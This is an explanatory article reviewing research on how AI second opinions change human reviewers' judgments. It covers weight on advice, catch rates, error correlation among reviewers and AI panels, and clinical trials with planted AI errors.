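# How AI second opinions affect human reviewers' independent judgment

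## What is independent judgment, and why does it matter when people consult an AI?

An AI second opinion is an AI system's answer that a person sees after forming their own view of the same case. For example, a doctor reads a patient's history, writes down a diagnosis, gives the case to a chatbot, and then keeps or changes the diagnosis after reading the reply. Programmers do the same with code, and forecasters with predictions. Psychologists, medical researchers and people who work on AI safety have all studied how this affects the person's own judgment. It matters for safety because many plans for using AI responsibly rely on a human to catch the AI's mistakes, and a person who ends up agreeing with the AI on everything won't catch any. But agreeing with the AI more often can also make a person more accurate, so someone can get better at a task by using an AI while becoming a weaker check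 on its errors in the same cases.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 50 American doctors would change their clinical decisions after consulting an AI. Each doctor watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt unusually tired and a little short of breath after a morning walk, then recovered after a few minutes' rest. At the end, the patient mentioned that their father had a heart attack in his early sixties. Under the guidelines used for scoring, the right response was full-dose aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Only 12% of the doctors chose it, while 62% chose a daily baby aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. The doctors then read an answer to the same case from OpenAI's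 GPT-4 and could change their own. On the last two of the study's four questions, they could chat with the model freely. Average scores across all four questions rose by 18 percentage points.

A person can also consult the AI before forming their own view, in which case its answer is an AI first opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders in a trial. In the second-opinion group, doctors worked up a case with ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, pasted the case and their answers into a customised GPT-4, and then revised or kept their answers. In the first-opinion group, doctors gave the AI the case at the start and could use its output as they wrote their answers. That order leaves no record of what the doctor would have thought alone, which makes the AI's influence harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to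 Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. In 20 of them, people gave an answer, saw the advice, and then gave a final answer.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People use the word for three different things, and a reviewer can have one of them without the others.

In the plainest sense, a reviewer's judgment is independent if the reviewer formed it without seeing the AI's answer, so the AI's output did not influence it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish this causal notion from a probabilistic one, in which two opinions are independent if learning one gives you no information about the other.

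The probabilistic notion is too strict if taken literally. Two competent jurors will usually agree because both respond to whether the defendant is guilty, so a guilty vote from one makes a guilty vote from the other more likely. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting majority votes, normally assumes the weaker condition that once you know the truth, one juror's opinion gives you no further information about another's. Even this condition fails when something besides the truth influences both jurors. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunny weather inclines every juror to see the good in the defendant, and they all vote to acquit without having talked to each other.

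So even a reviewer who works alone is not an independent check on an AI if they tend to go wrong on the same cases. The error correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 when the two judges' mistakes fall on unrelated cases and 1 when they fall on exactly the same ones.

A doctor and a language model can make the same mistake because they have learned from much of the same medical literature and work from the same case notes, with the same omissions. When Goh and colleagues retried the prompts from their chest-pain study on the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department, the same mistake 62% of the doctors had made unaided. A doctor who consulted that version could have had the wrong answer confirmed by a model that had never seen the doctor's answer, and this agreement would not have made the patient any safer.

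In the remaining sense, reviewers are independent if they are willing and able to dissent after comparing their answer with the AI's. Raees and Papangelis use a definition from Schemmer and colleagues, in which people rely on an AI appropriately when they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act accordingly. Reviewers need both the ability and the willingness to do this. A junior doctor who sees that the AI has misread an electrocardiogram but signs off anyway is able to dissent but unwilling. A senior colleague who overrules the AI on principle is willing to dissent, but will reject good advice along with the bad.

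A reviewer checking an AI has an independent judgment if they reached it without seeing the AI's answer and their errors don't tend to fall on the same cases as the AI's. Dissent is a separate step, in which the reviewer stands by that judgment when it differs from the AI's. A reviewer can form an excellent independent judgment and still give it up within seconds of reading the AI's answer.

### Why a change of mind is not yet a failure

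A person can change their answer after consulting an AI without losing independence. In the chest-pain study, 88% of the doctors started out wrong on the triage question, so most of them had good reason to change their answers.

For numerical judgments there is a standard account of how far a person ought to move. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a version of it to model someone who weighs each source by its precision, that is, by how little its errors scatter. Let k be the variance of the person's own errors divided by the variance of the adviser's. Then:

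final estimate = (first estimate + k × advice) / (1 + k)

If an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, k is 1 and the best final estimate lies halfway between their two estimates. If an AI's error variance is a quarter of the person's, k is 4 and the person should move four-fifths of the way to the AI's estimate. Someone who kept their original estimate would waste information, and people do waste it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers, and calculated the best possible revision for every trial. Participants gave their own judgments too much weight, even in the experiment where they were told how accurate they and the adviser were. They underweighted advice most when it came from the best advisers.

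The rule can go wrong in two ways, though. The weights depend on how accurate the person *believes* the AI to be, so someone who overrates it will give its answer too much weight. The rule also works only if the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated. If two equally accurate judges make errors that correlate at r, averaging their estimates leaves (1 + r)/2 of the original error variance, which is half when r is 0 but nine-tenths when r is 0.8. A second opinion from a judge who makes the same mistakes therefore adds very little, even though the agreement will feel like confirmation.

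Researchers track how far people actually move with the weight on advice (most papers write "weight of advice"). It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a doctor puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the doctor settles on 32%. The weight of the AI's advice is (32 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the doctor did not move, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's figure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 datasets that use this measure, treats a weight of 0.5 as a rational use of independent advice. The precision rule gives the same weight for an adviser as good as oneself.

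The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, unstable when the two are close, and outside the 0-to-1 range when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from Soll and Larrick, two researchers on advice-taking, that a mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies. For example, a mean of 0.3 could result from everyone moving about a third of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while the other seven ignore it.

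More importantly, the weight on advice does not show who was right. The doctor in the example has a weight of 0.3 whether the patient's true risk was 60%, in which case the doctor changed the estimate too little, or 15%, in which case the doctor should not have changed it at all.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the catch rate

Judging whether a change in a reviewer's judgment was harmful or useful requires knowing whether the AI's advice was correct. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

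These terms describe outcomes, and it helps to keep them apart from the habits of mind that may produce them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, and it leads to over-reliance. But a reviewer with no such bias, who weighs everything carefully and just doesn't know enough to spot the mistake, will over-rely too. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen answer on a later judgment, and it can push in either direction. With an AI first opinion, the answer that does the pulling is the AI's. With an AI second opinion, the reviewer already has an answer and may cling to that, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this as one reason why people make too little use of advice. (Models can anchor as well, on an answer that the user has put in the prompt.)

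When a question has one right and one wrong answer, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Raees and Papangelis list all eight and show that researchers score them differently. The older approach counts anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as having over-relied, including people who held that answer before they asked. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start. They do so for the sound reason that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the two already agreed, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes.

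The narrower count is the right one for measuring influence, but for measuring safety it leaves out errors that the reviewer and the AI share from the start, which also go through. The catch rate accounts for both kinds of error. It is the share of the AI's errors on which the human reviewer ends with the right answer, so it counts an error as missed whether the reviewer never had the right answer or had it and gave it up. The nearest measure in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme is "relative self-reliance", which is how often reviewers who began with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

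Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a different objection to the usual definitions. In their view, scoring each acceptance as right or wrong mixes up two failings: misjudging how often the AI is right, and failing to tell which cases it is right on. The objection has some merit, because a sensible person who follows a very good AI will sometimes follow it into a mistake, and it seems harsh to call that over-reliance. They instead define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. A person above that level over-relies and a person below it under-relies. They attribute any remaining loss to poor discrimination, meaning that the person followed the AI about as often as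 they should have but on the wrong occasions.

This account better explains how to be accurate, but it can mislead us about whether somebody is a useful check on the AI, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 80% of cases, an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the rates shows that both are right in 72% of cases, only the reviewer in 8%, only the AI in 18%, and neither in 2%. The AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer is right in 80% of those. This 80% is the unaided catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer gets right when working alone.

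If the reviewer sees the AI's answer after forming their own, and never changes an answer the two agree on, the result depends on two rates: how often the reviewer switches to the AI's answer when it is right, and how often when it is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that these rates averaged 34% and 20% across ten datasets. At those rates, the reviewer gains 34% of the 18 points on which only the AI was right, or about 6.1 points, and loses 20% of the 8 points on which only the reviewer was right, or 1.6 points. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 84.5%. But of the 10 AI errors in every hundred cases, the reviewer now ends up right on 6.4 instead of 8, so the catch rate falls from 80% to 64%.

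The pattern would be starker for a more trusting reviewer who adopted 90% of right corrections and 80% of wrong ones. Accuracy would gain 16.2 points from the right corrections and lose 6.4 from the wrong ones, reaching 89.8%, while the catch rate would drop to 16%.

| | Reviewer alone | Adopts 34% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones | Adopts 90% of right corrections and 80% of wrong ones |
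|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| Error correlation with the AI | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The bottom row compares how often the reviewer and the AI are both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. For the trusting reviewer, both end up wrong in 8.4% of cases. The reviewer's final error rate is 10.2% and the AI's is 10%, so unrelated errors would coincide in only about 1% of cases. Dividing the difference, 0.0738, by the square root of 0.102 × 0.898 × 0.1 × 0.9 gives 0.81. The reviewer's initial errors were unrelated to the AI's, but most of the final errors are ones the AI also made.

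Accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls. Right corrections raise accuracy, but they don't affect the catch rate because they happen only on cases where the AI was right. The catch rate depends only on the 80% the reviewer started with and on how often the reviewer gives in to a wrong answer, so giving in at all lowers it. But even the reviewer who accepts only 34% of right corrections could adopt about three-quarters of the wrong ones before becoming less accurate than when working alone.

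Guo and colleagues' standard gives an odd verdict here. Reviewer and AI disagree on 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those 26, or 69%. A rational reviewer who had only the two answers to go on would side with the AI every single time, reach 90% accuracy and catch nothing. Measured against that, both reviewers in the table under-rely on the AI, since they follow it in about 30% and 87% of disagreements. So a person can let through 84% of the AI's errors and still, from the point of view of accuracy, be too stubborn. (In Guo and colleagues' framework the rational decision-maker also sees the details of the case. If those details help to show who is right, the best reliance level falls below 100%.)

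Accuracy and checking don't have to conflict. A reviewer who could always tell a right correction from a wrong one would be accurate on 98% of cases and keep the full catch rate of 80%. Some real results point in that direction. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, showed doctors suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. The doctors corrected 85 (48%) of the 178 wrong diagnoses for which the model had the right answer, and a wrong suggestion led them to change only 1 of 69 right diagnoses to a wrong one. That last figure can't be used as a wrong-adoption rate of 1.5% in the example, because the 69 appear to be all the first diagnoses that were right, including those where GPT-5 was also right and there was no bad advice to resist.

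A low catch rate may not matter if accuracy is up, the AI stays right on 90% of cases, and its errors do no more harm than the reviewer's. It becomes a problem when the AI gets worse and the reviewer's habits stay the same. Suppose the AI is right on only 60% of a new kind of case, while a reviewer working alone would still get 80% right. The reviewer with the 34% and 20% rates now scores 77.7%, slightly worse than without the AI, and the trusting reviewer scores 65.2%. The earlier results would not have revealed this risk, because the trusting reviewer was the more accurate of the two on the old cases.

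The example may also overstate the catch rate because it assumes that the reviewer's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated at the start. In practice, both may find the same cases hard. If the reviewer knows the right answer on only half of the AI's errors, the catch rate starts at 50%, before the reviewer sees any advice. But the example also leaves out something that would raise the catch rate: a reviewer who shares the AI's mistake might notice it while reading the AI's reasoning.

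### From one reviewer to a panel

An obvious remedy for one weak check is to add more reviewers. How much this helps again depends on the error correlation. If n equally good judges make errors that correlate at r, the variance of their average error is the variance of a single judge's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With fully independent judges the factor would be 1/n. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

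effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers helps little because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is 3.3. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters and measured an average of 0.77 among three AI models from different companies, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

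The formula strictly applies to averages and assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated, but it works well as a rough guide to votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human panels on the same items were worth roughly twice as many independent judges, 4.0 to 5.8, though Kohli estimated this from pooled labels rather than individual people's records.

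People's errors can also become correlated without the people ever talking to one another, if they all consult the same AI. Suppose ten reviewers like the one in the worked example form their first answers separately, then all see the same AI's answer. Their final errors are now correlated because each reviewer's errors are correlated with the AI's. In this set-up, the correlation between any two reviewers is the square of the correlation between one reviewer and the AI. Reviewers who adopt 34% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones have a correlation of 0.19 with the AI, and so about 0.04 with each other. Ten of them are still equivalent to about 7.6 independent reviewers. Trusting reviewers have a correlation of 0.81 with the AI and about 0.66 with each other, so ten of them are equivalent to only 1.4 independent reviewers.

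## How far do people move when an AI disagrees with them?

Psychologists studied how people respond to advice that contradicts them long before chatbots existed, using human advisers. In their standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, one person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger ran it in 2000 with questions about the dates of historical events, and found that people discounted the advice in favour of their own first estimates. They argued that people do this because they know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the reasons behind somebody else's.

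Experiments on whether people follow algorithms' advice have had mixed results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported "algorithm aversion" in 2015, when they found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation" in 2019, because their participants moved further toward advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and not a person. These findings conflict less than their names suggest, since most of the participants in the 2019 study had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

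### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record of how people revise their beliefs. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is here the hidden method by which the AI arrives at its answer.) In the experiment, 377 Americans each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that the person was over 21. They set a slider, saw a message from an "AI Assistant" that read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then move the slider again. Either estimate could determine a $6 bonus, so participants had a reason to take both seriously. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after an AI second opinion.

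Participants' second estimate was identical to their first in 78.6% of the pairs and different in 21.4%. Some of this stability is unsurprising, because the AI often agreed with the participant. But the AI and the participant were on opposite sides of 50% in 37.5% of cases. Even if every change had followed one of these disagreements, participants would have kept their first estimate in about 43% of them.

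When people did move, how far depended on how sure they had been at first. If they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their estimates changed by less than one percentage point on average. People who were nearly certain moved by 20 to 29 points when the AI contradicted them, while those who were close to 50% moved by only about 8.

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, predicts the reverse. It works on odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

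final odds = first odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. This AI answered "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, so its ratio was 82.5/30, or 2.75. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that a person is over 21 has odds of 0.82, which the AI's answer should raise to 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Someone who starts at 2.5% has odds of about 0.026, which the same answer should raise to only 0.071, or 6.6%. The AI's answer should therefore move an undecided person much further than a nearly certain one.

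| First estimate | AI's answer | Average final estimate | Bayes' rule | Inertial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 6.6% | 29% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% | 48% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% | 52% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% | 71% |

The last column shows a simpler rule that fits the averages much better. Under this "inertial" rule, people change their estimate only if the AI contradicts it. If they already think the person is probably over 21 and the AI agrees, they keep their estimate. If the AI disagrees, they move it 56% of the way to 50%. With one adjustable number, this rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the data, compared with 42% for a version of Bayes' rule with three adjustable numbers. But Kovach and colleagues estimate that about a third of their participants were closer to the Bayesian pattern.

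The Bayesian column assumes that, given the person's true age, the AI's errors are independent of the participant's. Without that assumption, almost any movement from an intermediate belief is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule still doesn't allow movement from 0% or 100%, and participants who started there did move, though I hesitate to call this irrational.

Backing away from their first estimates when the AI disagreed may have been sensible, because participants were overconfident. About one in seven first estimates lay between 96% and 100%, but participants were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time.

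Participants could also move a long way without changing their answer. Those who began at 2.5% ended at 31.8% on average, still below 50%, whereas a shift of 8 points was enough to move someone at 45% past 50%. Participants with firm views therefore tended to keep their answers when the AI disagreed, whether or not they were right. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, less than a third of the way to the AI's 76.3%. Half of them had learned the AI's accuracy in advance, both overall and for each age group, and they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the rest.

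### Underweighting and double counting

Radiologists combined their judgment with an AI's no better than people guessing ages online did, despite having far more expertise. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and give the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, probabilities from an AI called CheXpert, both, or neither. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

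CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their error, by 4%, so they could use new information well.

In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists read every case alone before reading it again with the AI, which made it a true AI second opinion. In the others, the AI's figures were on the screen from the start of a reading. The researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. To work out what was going wrong, they compared readings of the same case by the same radiologist with and without the AI, using this equation:

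log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The model adds two weights to Bayes' rule, b for the AI's evidence and d for the radiologist's own view. Both weights would be 1 for someone who combined the two correctly. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

Underweighting can't fully explain the results, though. Someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI should have helped at least a little everywhere. Instead, it made the radiologists worse when its probability was middling and when they had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Agarwal and colleagues found that the equation fitted best when they assumed that the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The two were not independent, because both came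 largely from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how someone can underweight an AI and overreact to it at the same time. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI says 40%. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by 6, so a radiologist who took the AI's evidence as entirely new, and gave it full weight, would go from 30% to 72%. One who gave it a weight of 0.26 would multiply the odds by only about 1.6 and end at 41%. (For simplicity, this leaves the weight on the radiologist's own view at 1.)

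But the AI's 40% already reflects the same shadow. If a real abnormality with a shadow like this would usually have led the AI to give a figure above 40%, its answer is mild evidence against one, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate to perhaps 26%. So the radiologist gave the AI about a quarter of the weight its evidence seemed to deserve, and still moved 11 points in the wrong direction. Similarly, when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the two sources correctly would have lowered them.

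Now suppose the AI's estimate is 1% because it detected something the radiologist missed. If that evidence really is new, the radiologist should lower their estimate to about 4%, but at a weight of 0.26 they lower it only to 19%. The same habits that made the radiologist move too far in the previous case make them move too little here.

This also explains how the average effect could be close to zero. In about 25% of readings, the AI's answer added at least as much information as it would seem to if you ignored its overlap with what the radiologist had already seen. In these cases, seeing the answer cut the radiologists' error by 0.095; their average error was 0.22. In another 52%, the answer added less than it seemed to, and error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 22%, the answer seemed to point one way but, given what the radiologist had already seen, pointed the other, and error rose by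 0.042. Weighted by how often they occurred, these effects nearly cancel out.

These radiologists knew they were in a study and that patients' care did not depend on their answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), by contrast, followed radiologists in live clinical work who used an AI to help detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have examined the scans less carefully. The disagreement rate alone can't show which.

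### People who have no answer to defend

In these experiments, everyone had to give an estimate. Outside the laboratory, people can also say they don't know, and AI advice seems to make them much less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to get the right answer.

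In the first experiment, participants without an AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult one. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the researchers later displayed the AI's answer automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

The participants also became less accurate and more confident. In the second experiment, they answered 28% of questions correctly without the AI and 10% with it, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Because the AI was almost always wrong, these percentages are close to catch rates. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with the AI to 17% and made them consult it slightly less often, but they still hardly ever declined to answer.

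This looks like the opposite of the result from Kovach and colleagues, who found that people mostly kept their own estimates. The most likely reason is that many participants had no estimate of their own to keep on the film questions. They also didn't have to record an answer before consulting the AI, so its answer was closer to a first opinion than a second one, and weight on advice can't be calculated without a first answer. Their reliance on the AI was understandable, because they couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions it would fail, and some newer models the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. The result is still worrying for oversight, because a reviewer who says "I don't know" can pass a case on to someone better qualified. The catch rate misses this benefit because it counts only right answers.

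### Agreement among several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested the effect of consulting several AIs instead of one. The 348 participants made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple decision tree that was right on 70% of the cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned its reasoning into a short written explanation.

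Small panels of AI advisers made people more accurate than a single adviser did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people over-relied on them. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding which adviser to follow. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments found something similar with human groups. People went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer on an easy visual task in 37% of trials.

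Following a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members are independent. These advisers had all learned from the same 500 training cases, so their agreement, like that of Kohli's nine language models, was weaker evidence than it looked. A person who treats each agreeing AI as an independent source counts the same evidence more than once, as the radiologists did.

### What an unchanged answer means

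A reviewer who keeps their answer when an AI disagrees may not have considered the AI's argument at all, so an unchanged answer is not necessarily a sign of independence. In the age-guessing experiment, the median participant submitted a first estimate after 4 seconds and a final one after 7, which leaves about three seconds to read the AI's answer and respond. Participants took longer when the AI contradicted them, so they were not simply clicking through.

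Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, studied a related question, whether people revise their opinion *of the AI* as they see it succeed and fail. They reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people decided whether to use an AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated how likely the AI was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating did not change. The ratings that did change moved about as far as Bayes' rule would require (a slope of 0.95), but with the unchanged ratings included, the average movement was only about half of what the rule would require (a slope of 0.49).

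Biswas and colleagues avoid calling the unchanged ratings inertia, because people can update their beliefs correctly and still report the same rating. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time and holds this view as firmly as if they had seen it answer ten questions, seven of them correctly. One more correct answer should raise their estimate to 72.7%. If they round to the nearest ten, they will still report 70%.

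If reviewers move little because of inertia, the effect on oversight is mixed. A reviewer who never reconsiders an answer catches as many errors as they would alone, but gains nothing from the AI. Inertia about the AI's reliability is more dangerous, because a reviewer who has come to trust the AI and barely changes that opinion after new failures will keep trusting it after it gets worse.

### Too little, too much, or on the wrong cases?

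Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on how well people and AI do together. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended a lot on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI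 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

When a person has the final say, the person and the AI together can score below the AI alone only if the person rejects more right answers than they correct wrong ones. This happened in the hotel task, where human review lowered accuracy overall. In the bird task, the AI was wrong on 27% of the images and the final answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI's, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

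*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems had closed the gap. But the shortfall returned in a much larger update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with an AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results vary widely in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

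On average, people who have already formed a view move too little toward an AI that is better than they are. Persuading them to move more would raise their accuracy but lower their catch rate, as it did for the trusting reviewer in the worked example. The bigger problem is that they move on the wrong cases. The radiologists moved toward the AI when it repeated what they had already seen and held back when it had something to add. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people adopted wrong advice more than half as often as right advice.

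People may be able to learn to do better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its answers, combinations did better than the person or the AI alone in studies that gave this feedback, and worse in studies that didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so feedback may not have caused the difference. It is a plausible cause, though, because an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people need to find out which answers were wrong before they can learn to resist such explanations.

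## What happens to doctors' diagnoses when the AI is wrong?

Doctors often follow wrong advice from an AI, including on cases they could have diagnosed without it. How often this happens in hospitals is hard to measure, because nobody there knows at the time which of the AI's answers are wrong. Researchers instead give doctors past or invented cases with known answers, and either plant errors in the AI's advice or record a real system's errors. In most of these experiments, doctors received the advice with the case, so the results show the effect of an AI first opinion rather than a second one.

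### Planted errors

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in NEJM AI in 2026. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to accurate recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The doctors could read the recommendations from the start, without first committing to a diagnosis.

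*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI diagnosed ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited as evidence a test of her muscles' electrical activity that was not in the case notes.

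The doctors given accurate advice scored 84.9% on a rubric covering their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with accurate advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a bad recommendation. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

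But the trial had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice. Part of the gap exists because the doctors given bad advice missed the help that good advice would have provided. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether that training made them more resistant to bad advice.

An earlier study, led by Sarah Jabbour and published in 2023, did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. Bihorac reports that 457 clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed cases of acute respiratory failure, and that their accuracy fell 11.3 points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, one whose errors followed a consistent pattern. The clinicians again saw the predictions together with the cases. Some were also shown which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used, which might have revealed that it was relying on the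 wrong ones, but this recovered little of the lost accuracy.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The radiologists saw each suggestion as they read the mammogram, before recording their own rating.

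| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

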